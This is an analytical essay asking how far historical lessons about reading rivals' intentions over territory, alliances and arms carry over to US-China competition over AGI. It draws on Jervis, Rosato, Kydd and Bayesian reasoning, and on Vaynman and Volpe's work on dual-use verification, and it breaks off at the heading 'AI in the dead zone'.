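# Where the lessons of territorial rivalry fail for reading rivals' intentions about AI

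## How states have read each other's aims over land, allies and arms

Governments have always had to estimate what other governments plan to do. For most of the past two centuries, they worried about plans involving territory, alliances and armaments, and diplomats, soldiers and later scholars drew methods and general lessons from that record. In the 2020s, governments have also had to assess rivals' plans to develop or deploy advanced artificial intelligence (AI) first. The United States and China are the two main competitors, and much of the work is done by private companies that sell the same technology to ordinary customers. How far the earlier lessons apply to AI depends on what those lessons relied on.

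An intention here means what a state plans to do and under what conditions. It differs from a capability, which is what the state can do, and from a motive, which is why it wants to act. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how leaders and intelligence services judge adversaries, distinguishes expansionist states, which press to extend their power, from opportunistic ones, which would like to extend it but hold back while the likely losses look high. In calm periods, the two may behave the same way.

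Three AI terms also recur. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ, and most of those in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) also include some degree of autonomy. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Compute is the processing power used to train and run those models, which specialized chips in data centers provide.

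### A province, a secret convention and a shipbuilding law

Under the Treaty of Frankfurt of May 1871, France gave up Alsace and part of Lorraine to the new German Empire. Foreign ministries knew what France wanted back. The provinces were marked on maps, Parisians hung mourning wreaths on the statue representing Strasbourg in the Place de la Concorde, and a French army would have had to cross a frontier watched by German officers to retake them. But this motive, though open and constant, did not show whether France intended to go to war. No French government started a war for the provinces in the next four decades, and France made their return a war aim only after Germany had declared war in August 1914.

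The alliance that France and Russia concluded between 1891 and 1894 was harder to read. Outsiders saw French warships visit Kronstadt, Russian sailors parade through Toulon and Russian bonds sell in Paris. But the two governments kept their military convention secret, even from the French parliament. It bound each party to fight Germany if Germany attacked the other, or if Germany backed an Italian attack on France or an Austro-Hungarian attack on Russia. It also required both to mobilize at once if Germany or one of its allies mobilized. Rivals could therefore be fairly sure that a commitment existed, but they had to guess what would trigger it, which was most of what they needed to know about the allies' intentions.

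Germany published its plans for naval expansion, but Britain could not tell from them what the fleet was for. The Naval Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships and the law of 1900 raised the figure to 38, so the British Admiralty knew the planned size of the fleet years before German yards began building the ships. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, who reasoned that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct. Germany did build the fleet against Britain, but the British tended to overlook that their own navy could threaten German trade and colonies in any quarrel.

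### The security dilemma, signals and indices

The naval rivalry is an example of what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. This is rarely a problem inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but it is common between states. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy large enough for that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Two states that both want to keep things as they are can end up in an arms race, because each sees the other's weapons and has to guess why they were built.

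The dilemma is less severe when the weapons and policies that protect a state look different from those used for attack. A satisfied state, one content with what it has, can then arm in ways that an aggressor would not choose. Satisfied states can recognize one another, and an aggressor gives warning because it has to build offensive weapons before it can use them. Observers therefore look for acts that a satisfied state would have no reason to perform. Jervis notes that a new transport facility alarms neighbors more if it has no commercial value, because only military reasons can then explain it. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, applied the same reasoning to Germany in January 1939. When Mussolini assured him that Hitler was arming for defense, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what the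 additional arms were for.

Chamberlain's inference was sound, but the method often fails. Jervis points out that states underestimate how threatening they look to others, so they tend to read a frightened rival's response as proof of aggression. There was also a long dispute over whether offensive and defensive arms differ at all. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat who took part in the interwar disarmament talks, thought a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it one was looking at.

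In an earlier book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis had sorted the evidence into two classes. A signal is something a state says or does to influence what others believe about it. An index is a feature of its behavior that it cannot easily manipulate because, as the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* puts it in summary, the behavior demands too much of the actor or is too integral to what the actor is. A peace speech is a signal, while the state of a country's rolling stock or grain reserves is closer to an index. The line between the two depends partly on the observer's theory of how states work. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an analyst who believes that governments start wars to distract their own people will treat social unrest as an index of coming aggression, while a colleague who doubts that theory will see no evidence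 of intentions in it.

A signal that a state sends deliberately can still be informative. If an act uses up resources that the state cannot recover, or limits its later choices, a state with hostile aims may be unwilling to imitate it. Scholars call such an act a costly signal, and much of the dispute over whether states can know each other's aims is about how often these signals are available.

### Whether aims can be known

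Sebastian Rosato takes the most skeptical position. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither the domestic character of states nor their behavior is a reliable guide to their intentions. He later used the name intentions pessimism for this view that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers mean them no harm. He defends it in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a policy brief for the journal *International Security*, arguing that plans about the use of force are private and that, even in a democracy, the handful of people who hold them want to keep them secret and can lie if pressed.

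Rosato argues that indirect evidence does not fill the gap. Even with the archives open, scholars still disagree about whether Imperial Germany sought security or hegemony. Knowing the answer would not reveal how it planned to act, since a state that wants only security may try to get it by eliminating its rivals. Great powers seldom disarm enough to prove anything, because doing so would leave them exposed. They also need a mix of weapons for several missions at once, so their arsenals are a poor guide to their intentions. Aggressors have reason to hide their aims, and even peaceful states sometimes have reason to look fierce. Rosato considers future change a more serious problem than all the others, because even a correct reading of a state's current intentions becomes outdated when new leaders take office, existing leaders change their minds or the balance of power shifts.

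Rosato supports his thesis with history as well as deduction. According to Irfan (2023), in a review of *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, the book-length version tests the thesis on five relationships in which optimists would most expect to find trust, and concludes that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other throughout. This is a demanding test because the cases are the least favorable to his theory. However, Rosato's standard is whether states reached confidence, and a government that moves from thinking war likely to thinking it unlikely has learned something useful even if it is still uncertain. Irfan raises a different difficulty, that intentions belong to individual minds and it is unclear how those of several leaders combine into the intention of a state.

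Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser are the best-known defenders of the opposite view. Glaser argues that limiting offensive forces hurts a state that wants to expand much more than one that wants only security, because the first gives up its chance to expand. Restraint in arming, or a preference for defensive weapons, can therefore reveal a benign aim, and a buildup beyond what defense requires can reveal a hostile one. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, generalizes the point, arguing that states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

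*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) adapted his model for the laboratory. Two states meet twice, and each time both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each knows whether it is benign or hostile but does not know the other's type. Either type gets 0 if both defect and loses 1 if it cooperates while the other defects. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, while a hostile state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Trust, *t*, is the probability that the other side is benign. If the states met only once and hostile states always defected, a benign state would expect 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting, so it would cooperate only if *t* were above one half.

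A second meeting makes reassurance possible below that level. A factor α scales the payoffs of the first meeting to reflect how much is at stake in it compared with the second. Suppose that benign states cooperate at the first meeting, that hostile ones defect, and that a benign state cooperates at the second only with a partner that cooperated at the first. A hostile state could cooperate once in order to exploit its partner later, but with these payoffs it will defect immediately if the first meeting offers enough gain, which requires α ≥ 2*t*. A benign state will risk cooperating first if its possible loss is small enough, which requires α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). For any positive *t* below one half, the upper limit exceeds the lower one, so there is always some level of stakes at which cooperation proves a benign aim. When *t* is 0.2, α must be between 0.4 and about 0.67.

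Realists such as Rosato had objected that the conditions for a credible signal almost never exist, because benign states dare not cooperate when the stakes are high, and hostile states cooperate too when the stakes are low. In the model, a middle range of stakes does allow a credible signal, but it shrinks quickly as trust falls. With *t* at 0.1, it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25, and real governments cannot set the stakes of a crisis that precisely.

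When Yoder and Haynes tested the game on experimental subjects, the results partly supported both camps. Benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicts. But they cooperated much less than the model implies, and low initial trust hampered them, although in theory a suitable choice of stakes should have overcome it. A laboratory experiment cannot show how ministers behave, but this one suggests that a signal that should convince a rational observer may leave a real one in considerable doubt.

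Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, make a related objection to the standard models, which assume that the meaning of a costly signal is self-evident and leave out how its receivers perceive it. Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence receivers use, drawing on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports about British assessments of Nazi Germany and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. She compared three expectations: that observers infer an adversary's aims from its military capabilities, from costly actions such as interventions and treaties, or from evidence they attend to selectively, according to their own beliefs and their organizations' routines.

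Selective attention was the explanation that fitted best. Leaders gave great weight to vivid personal evidence, especially their impressions of the other side's leader in private meetings. Chamberlain returned from Germany in September 1938 convinced that Hitler would keep his word to him, and gave up that belief only after German troops marched into Czechoslovakia the following March. The British Chiefs of Staff, when they discussed German intentions at all, inferred them from the pace of rearmament and the military balance. American intelligence analysts likewise relied on Soviet weapons inventories. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to what such services have the staff and data to do. Weapons can be counted and tracked over years, and an organization that has done so will use those data when asked about intentions. Some of the American estimates were also circular, because analysts made assumptions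 about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces and then inferred intentions from the projection.

She does not judge whether any of these readings were correct, which would require knowing what the adversary's leaders intended. Her finding is therefore about how states read aims, and it does not directly support either Rosato or Kydd on how well states can read them.

Scholars disagree about whether Soviet actions reassured the West at the end of the Cold War. Kydd argues that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the West by doing things that an expansionist would not have done. According to Irfan, Rosato argues that the Soviet Union stopped competing because it had run out of resources, and that the two sides continued to doubt each other. In Yarhi-Milo's account, Gorbachev's costly acts did matter to Reagan, but Reagan took them seriously because of his private meetings with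 Gorbachev. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same acts and did not change his mind.

Glaser, Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen answered Rosato in the correspondence *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). The argument continued in the same journal in the summer of 2026 with an exchange about Chinese aims. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues responded to an article by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan.

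### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it easier to see what the parties disagree about. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability, before the new evidence arrives, that the rival has a hostile aim, divided by the probability that it does not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the aim is hostile, divided by the probability of seeing it if the aim is not. A ratio far above 1 points toward hostility, and one far below 1 points away from it. The observer learns almost nothing from evidence with a ratio near 1, however dramatic the evidence looks.

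In a hypothetical case, a government puts the probability that its neighbor plans an attack at 0.3, then learns that the neighbor is building a railway to an empty stretch of their border. The government thinks the neighbor would build the railway with probability 0.9 if it planned to attack and 0.1 if it did not. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The posterior odds are therefore about 3.86, or a probability of about 0.79. If a mining company has found copper near the end of the line, however, a peaceful neighbor would probably build the railway too, say with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio then drops to 1.125 and the posterior probability to about 0.33. The railway could carry the same troops in both cases, but in the second it is only weak evidence that the neighbor plans to attack.

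Each position in the dispute can be expressed in terms of the formula. A costly signal is an act with a likelihood ratio far from 1. Rosato argues that rivals try to make hostile and peaceful states look alike, which would push the ratio back toward 1. He also argues that aims can change, so a posterior probability may describe an aim the state no longer holds. Yarhi-Milo's leaders disagree about the ratio itself because they hold different theories about which acts go with which aims. Some of them hardly revise their beliefs at all, which violates the rule if they accept that the evidence is informative. The circular intelligence estimates also violate it, because they count one assumption twice, first as a prior and then as evidence.

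### Five conditions behind the older methods

States used quite different methods to read each other's aims over land, alliances and arms, but any success those methods had depended on the same conditions.

1. *An identifiable object.* Observers could say what the rival would have if it succeeded. With Alsace-Lorraine they could draw it on a map, and with the German fleet they could read the number of battleships in a statute.
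2. *Actions specific to the aim.* Some preparations made sense for a hostile purpose and little sense otherwise, like the railway before anyone found copper. For technologies, scholars discuss this under the name of distinguishability, the ease of telling military uses from civilian ones.
3. *A government that controls those actions.* The German state ordered the battleships and the general staffs of France and Russia negotiated the convention, so an observer who saw the act could attribute it to the government whose aims were in question.
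4. *An aim that lasts long enough to be read and answered.* French resentment over the lost provinces outlived a whole generation of ministers, and a battleship took years to build. Minds could still change, and Jervis counts the fear that a satisfied state may become dissatisfied later among the basic difficulties of cooperation, but the change was usually slower than the response.
5. *Signals that are costly to fake.* A state that gave up weapons or territory lost something that it would have needed for an attack.

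These conditions held to varying degrees, never perfectly. France and Russia kept the trigger for their convention secret, and British observers who knew the size of the planned German fleet still argued about its purpose. The older methods worked better where more of the conditions held.

The argument from history to AI has two premises. The first is that the methods worked, to the extent they did, because these five conditions held. The second is that competition in AI breaks some or all of them. If both are true, the lessons do not carry over unchanged, and a government that applies them by habit will trust its reading of a rival more than the evidence supports. A follower of Rosato can accept the first premise and add that the methods worked less often than their users believed. The second premise is empirical and may be true for some conditions but not others.

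## What it means for a state to intend to build AGI

A province has borders, and on any given day one state or the other holds it. When French troops entered Strasbourg in November 1918, anyone could see that France had recovered what it lost in 1871. A government that intends to build AGI has a much less definite aim. People who use the term disagree about what would count as AGI, and many doubt that it will arrive on one particular day. An essay in Lawfare contrasts this with the space race, which clearly ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon.

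### Definitions in use

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, has long defined AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, so a system need not outperform people, work autonomously or cover most jobs. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics*, Henry and Shattuck's report on a 2025 conference, requires AGI to equal or surpass human experts across a broad range of tasks and also to be able to improve itself. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors left each contributor free to define both "AGI" and "race".

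OpenAI and its investor Microsoft needed something more exact, because Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their attempts. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A very lucrative program that only wrote software could pass that test and still not meet the charter's definition. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technical progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. Rival governments are unlikely to find a workable test more easily than two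 partners with a strong financial interest in one.

Governments use the terms even more loosely. The American defense act of December 2025 set up a committee whose task, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), is to examine the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). American policy therefore already addresses AGI, although a government can study a technology without planning to build it. In September 2026 President Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications, as The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports. Specialists reserve that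 term for AI far beyond human ability, but official American usage now applies it to AI of every kind, including whatever the American and Chinese governments discuss in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" described in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Translation adds to the confusion. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, and Chinese official documents often use it where an English speaker would write "AI". Likewise, an article in China-US Focus describes a 2019 American executive order as part of a strategy of leadership "in the AGI domain", although the order's title mentions only artificial intelligence. Counts of official references to AGI in either country therefore partly reflect translators' choices.

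The differences between these definitions already matter for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on September 3, 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares Astra's results with the charter. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7 percent under the standard conditions, when it could not. Human testers solve essentially all of the environments. Astra also scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 percent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on a test of automating multi-step workflows.

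Astra arguably qualifies as AGI under the CNAS definition, since it reaches human levels on quite varied tasks. It probably does not qualify under OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra scores 41.4 percent on multi-step workflows, though no benchmark samples the whole economy. Henry and Shattuck's definition requires that a system be able to improve itself, which none of these scores measures.

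Public statements about Astra were just as divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived but did not define it, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the ARC-AGI result impressive but no proof of AGI. If a Chinese company had released the same model with the same scores, American officials could have agreed on every fact about it and still disagreed about whether China had reached its supposed goal.

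One option is to define AGI by its purpose. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, separates commercial systems built for the public and the economy from state systems built for defense, intelligence and national survival. This distinction is closer to what rival governments worry about. But to apply it, an observer would already have to know a program's purpose, which is what the observer is trying to find out. Max also expects state programs to borrow advances from commercial ones, so a country that set out to build only commercial AGI would still be developing techniques that a state program could use.

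### Four aims under one name

Talk of "racing to AGI" conflates at least four aims. A government may want its country to build the most capable model, to spread AI through the economy, to use AI in the armed forces, or to gain lasting dominance over its rivals. It can have any combination of these aims, or none, and the phrase does not specify which ones an observer means.

A government could want the most capable model for prestige, as governments once wanted to be first on the Moon, and have no plans to use it. Speakers at the conference that Henry and Shattuck describe thought the United States led in frontier models but lagged in putting AI to use. Their comparison is about results, not intentions, but it shows that a country can lead in building models without leading in using them.

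A country does not need to build the leading model to spread AI through its economy. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, expect the United States and China to control the future of AI, but other countries can still want AI in their hospitals and factories, and can buy or download models to use there. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, attributes this kind of economic aim to Beijing, though other analysts disagree. Military use does not require building the leading model either. Ukraine has put AI into its drones and targeting software during its war with Russia, though it has no frontier developer and no ambition to dominate the world through AI.

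People who doubt that AGI is coming can still seek technological dominance. The Wire China describes a Trump administration that seemed rather skeptical of AGI and superintelligence but strongly emphasized keeping American technology dominant worldwide. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having 80 percent of the world use the American "tech stack", meaning the chips, data centers, models and standards on which AI runs. A country could reach that share by selling good, cheap products, without ever building AGI.

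A theory about the effects of AGI connects the four aims. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* states the theory directly, predicting that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin finds a similar belief behind American strategy, that whoever reaches AGI first wins a permanent advantage. Graylin thinks this belief needs closer examination. If it is right, building the best model and gaining dominance are nearly the same aim.

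There are good reasons to doubt the theory that AGI would bring dominance. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, before it gained wealth or power. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would neither enable a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor provide a perfect defense against one. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead therefore could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. For reading a rival's intentions, though, whether the theory is true matters less than whether the rival's leaders believe it. Leaders who do not believe it may fund frontier research without seeking dominance.

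Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND argued for separating the contests in July 2025, in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Summarizing the article, Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China:

- to innovate, which they equate with the race for AGI;
- to integrate AI into national security organizations;
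- to integrate it into the economy while managing the disruption;
- to shape the global tech stack;
- the "race to the bottom", in which both sides cut corners on safety.

They give the United States a narrow lead in innovation, with the best Chinese models only months behind, and consider its position in the next three races much less secure. China leads the world in installing industrial robots, for example, and offers subsidized digital infrastructure to developing countries that American investors neglect. The race to the bottom differs from the others because neither government intends it, and it could result from the other four even if both were entirely honest about what they wanted.

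On this account, evidence about one race may be very weak evidence about another. A government that wanted only higher productivity would install robots, and so would one that also wanted AGI, so the likelihood ratio of robot installations between those two aims is close to 1. Some acts serve one aim at the expense of another. Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" when he justified exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Those sales spread the American tech stack, but American developers need the same chips to train larger models.

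### "Build it if the other side does"

A government may also intend to build AGI if its rival does and to hold back otherwise. The Franco-Russian convention was conditional too, but one of its triggers was mobilization, which foreign agents could easily observe because it filled railway stations with soldiers. "If the other side builds AGI" has no such visible trigger. It could refer to starting a program, coming close or succeeding, and CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. A government that waits for certainty may act too late, so it has a reason to act on suspicion.

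A simple game with invented payoffs shows why such a plan is hard to classify as aggressive or defensive. It is a version of the stag hunt, which Jervis used to introduce the security dilemma. Two states each decide whether to build or hold back. A state with a conditional aim gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if only it builds, 1 if both build and 0 if only the other builds. If it thinks the other will build with probability *q*, it expects 3(1 − *q*) from holding back and 2(1 − *q*) + *q* from building, so it builds whenever *q* is above one half. A state that wants dominance gets 4 if only it builds and the same payoffs otherwise, so it builds whatever *q* is.

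Suppose an observer sees a state building AGI, and that state's *q* is 0.6. Both types of state would build at that value, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing about which type it is. If *q* were 0.3, only a state that wanted dominance would build, so building would reveal its type. The observer therefore can't interpret the act without knowing what the builder believed about its rival, which is also hidden.

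Beliefs about *q* can also turn a conditional aim into an unconditional one. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes a common American argument that China would race whatever the United States did, so the United States should race too rather than try diplomacy. In the game, this amounts to setting *q* at 1. Chinese officials who believed the same about the United States would also choose to build. Each side would then take the other's program as confirmation, and neither would find out how the other would have responded to restraint.

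A plan made for defensive reasons may also involve hostile acts. CNAS advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. American planners would call these precautions, but Chinese planners could reasonably see them as preparations for sabotage and theft. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not the feared capability is real. Yarhi-Milo's categories do not fit this case well. Her opportunistic state expands when it expects to lose little by doing so, while a conditional builder acts because it has come to see restraint as dangerous. Once it has built AGI, however, it has the same means of seeking dominance as a state that wanted dominance from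 the start.

### Were territorial aims any clearer?

Territorial aims could be vague. In December 1897 Bernhard von Bülow, the German foreign secretary, told the Reichstag that Germany too demanded its place in the sun, but did not say how large. Hitler's *Lebensraum*, or living space, lay in the east and had no fixed outer frontier. Spheres of influence could be vaguer still. When Churchill and Stalin met in Moscow in October 1944, they divided influence in southeastern Europe by percentages, giving the Soviet Union 90 percent in Romania and 75 percent in Bulgaria, but never settled what those percentages meant in practice.

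This objection is right about ultimate ambitions. A British official in 1900 was hardly better placed to know how much Germany wanted than an American official is today to know what China wants from AI. But states with vague territorial ambitions had to pursue them in particular places. Bülow was speaking about Kiaochow, a bay on the Chinese coast that German forces had occupied the month before. Hitler said in September 1938 that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and when German troops entered Prague six months later, everyone could see that he had broken his word. A government that says it wants useful AI and has no interest in AGI runs much less risk of being caught breaking its word, because there is no agreed line between the two that others could see it cross.

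Some inputs to AI can be counted at an earlier stage. Henry and Shattuck suggest tracking measurable capacities such as the volume of training computation, the energy supply secured for it and verified access to critical minerals. In October 2025 OpenAI announced compute thresholds for models that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI. Such measures are roughly equivalent to counting the German fleet's battleships. Like that count, they don't show what a state intends, because compute can serve any of the four aims.

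Some aims in AI therefore meet the condition of having an identifiable object better than others. When a state seeks economic or military use, an observer can at least describe the object, such as the share of factories that run on AI or the weapons that depend on it. When it seeks the most capable model, which model counts depends on the tests chosen, and the next release may displace it. AGI and lasting dominance, the aims that alarm rivals most, have no agreed test.

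A state can also have both territorial and technological reasons to want the same place, as China might with Taiwan. The island's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, so Chinese control of it would affect how much compute China and the United States could each obtain. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the competition over AI, and a blockade or invasion would have a clear territorial aim whatever its other motives. But Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* predicts that American technology controls will lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. This forecast is not evidence of a Chinese plan. If it is right, though, when China would act against Taiwan may depend partly on its access to chips, and an observer who treats the island purely as a territorial question could misjudge when the danger is greatest.

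## Telling a civilian AI program from a military one

A naval attaché who saw a battleship under construction knew that the government was preparing for some kind of war at sea. Shipping lines had no use for such a ship, because heavy guns and armor earned no fares and left little room for cargo. An attaché who sees a very large data center today learns much less, because a company that sells AI to ordinary customers needs the same building, chips and electricity whatever its government plans. If data centers are typical, AI does not meet the second condition that the older methods depend on, that some actions make sense for one aim and little sense for another.

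A very large data center can be weak evidence of a rival's intentions, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.30 to a rival seeking dominance through AI and 0.70 to its aims being commercial. Say a state seeking dominance would have a very large data center with probability 0.95, and a state with commercial aims would have one with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so seeing the data center raises the observer's estimate that the rival seeks dominance from 0.30 to about 0.31. The observer would need sixteen independent observations with that likelihood ratio to reach even odds. Data centers are not independent evidence, however, because a company that builds one often plans another.

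Now suppose the observer assigns the same 0.30 probability to a rival preparing to fight at sea, and 0.70 to it wanting only a merchant fleet. If a rival preparing to fight would start building a battleship with probability 0.95, and one wanting only a merchant fleet would do so with probability 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 19. Seeing the rival start a battleship then raises the observer's estimate that it is preparing to fight to about 0.89.

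The battleship is much weaker evidence about whether the state that builds it means to attack, which was the question that troubled British observers of the German fleet. A state that only wanted to defend itself might also build battleships. If the probability of that is, say, 0.80, the ship raises the probability that the state means to attack only from 0.30 to about 0.34. But the ship still shows that the program is military, and observers of AI may be unable to tell even that.

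### Detecting cheats and exposing secrets

The most systematic account of how technologies differ in this respect is Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), an article in *International Organization* on why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. Almost all technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Every modern arms control agreement limits something with a civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why agreements fail. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties matter, which they call distinguishability and integration.

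Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether they come from separate design and production processes, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. By these criteria, warships are easy to distinguish from civilian ships, but military uses of biotechnology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, partly because some lethal agents also have peaceful uses and are too small to see.

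Integration is how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and additional units are cheap. Nuclear technology has low integration because it serves a few military missions and one main civilian purpose, usually at isolated sites.

Each side of an agreement needs enough information to detect cheating, but the inspections that provide it may also expose secrets. Inspectors have to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and they learn more than the agreement requires when the technology is widespread. For example, an inspector checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones may also learn how the factory makes its power systems and how many military drones it could produce in a war. A rival could use that knowledge to compete with the factory or to bomb it.

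| | Few, isolated uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Inspections are risky, but states can often check from outside (warships) |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | States need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them (cyber weapons) |

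Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". The nuclear case shows why integration matters as much as distinguishability. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors inside the plant can check which it is doing. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use such inspections for nuclear industrial espionage, but they raised no wider military objection. They also saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

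The theory is about treaties, but it also applies to reading intentions. Low distinguishability makes violations hard to detect because the same activity is about equally likely under either aim, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. High integration then makes it risky for an innocent state to clear itself by letting its rival inspect.

### What the record of 24 technologies supports

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology they could identify that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, mostly over the past 150 years. They found 24 technologies, five of which changed character over time, making 29 episodes in all. They rated each episode high or low on both properties, then examined the agreements states signed and the records of failed talks. By their own grading, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

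Over time, it became easier to tell civilian long-range rockets from military ones. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space program and its nuclear missiles. American satellites could find the facilities, but analysts could not tell the two programs apart. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, it therefore demanded inspections of both military and civilian rocket sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

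By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had diverged. Space launchers grew larger to lift heavier payloads, and crews still fueled them with liquid propellant at well-known sites above ground. Missiles went into hardened underground silos. American intelligence analysts could easily tell them apart in a 1971 estimate, and the United States stopped demanding inspections in the talks that produced the SALT agreements on strategic weapons. Other scholars credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the estimate's conclusions were based on visible differences between the rockets, which better cameras alone would not have created.

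Over the same decade, it became harder to tell what a spacecraft was for. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. By then American forces depended on satellites for far more than nuclear missions. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

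The comparison is persuasive because it involves the same two governments in the same years. They signed the SALT II agreement on missiles in June 1979 while their talks on satellites were making no progress, so bad relations alone cannot explain the difference. However, a government that does not want a limit can always say that nobody could verify it, and from 1983 the Reagan administration had a reason not to want one, because it was pursuing missile defenses in space. The archives show what officials said about verification, but it is harder to know how much that concern influenced their decisions.

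Only five of the 23 episodes fall in the dead zone, so the evidence for it is also thinner than the total suggests. In three of the five (cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space weapons since 1970), states considered limits but did not agree on any. States did agree on a treaty for biological weapons, but without verification. For motor vehicles, the data set shows only that there were no agreements, which may mean that no government wanted one.

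### AI in the dead zone

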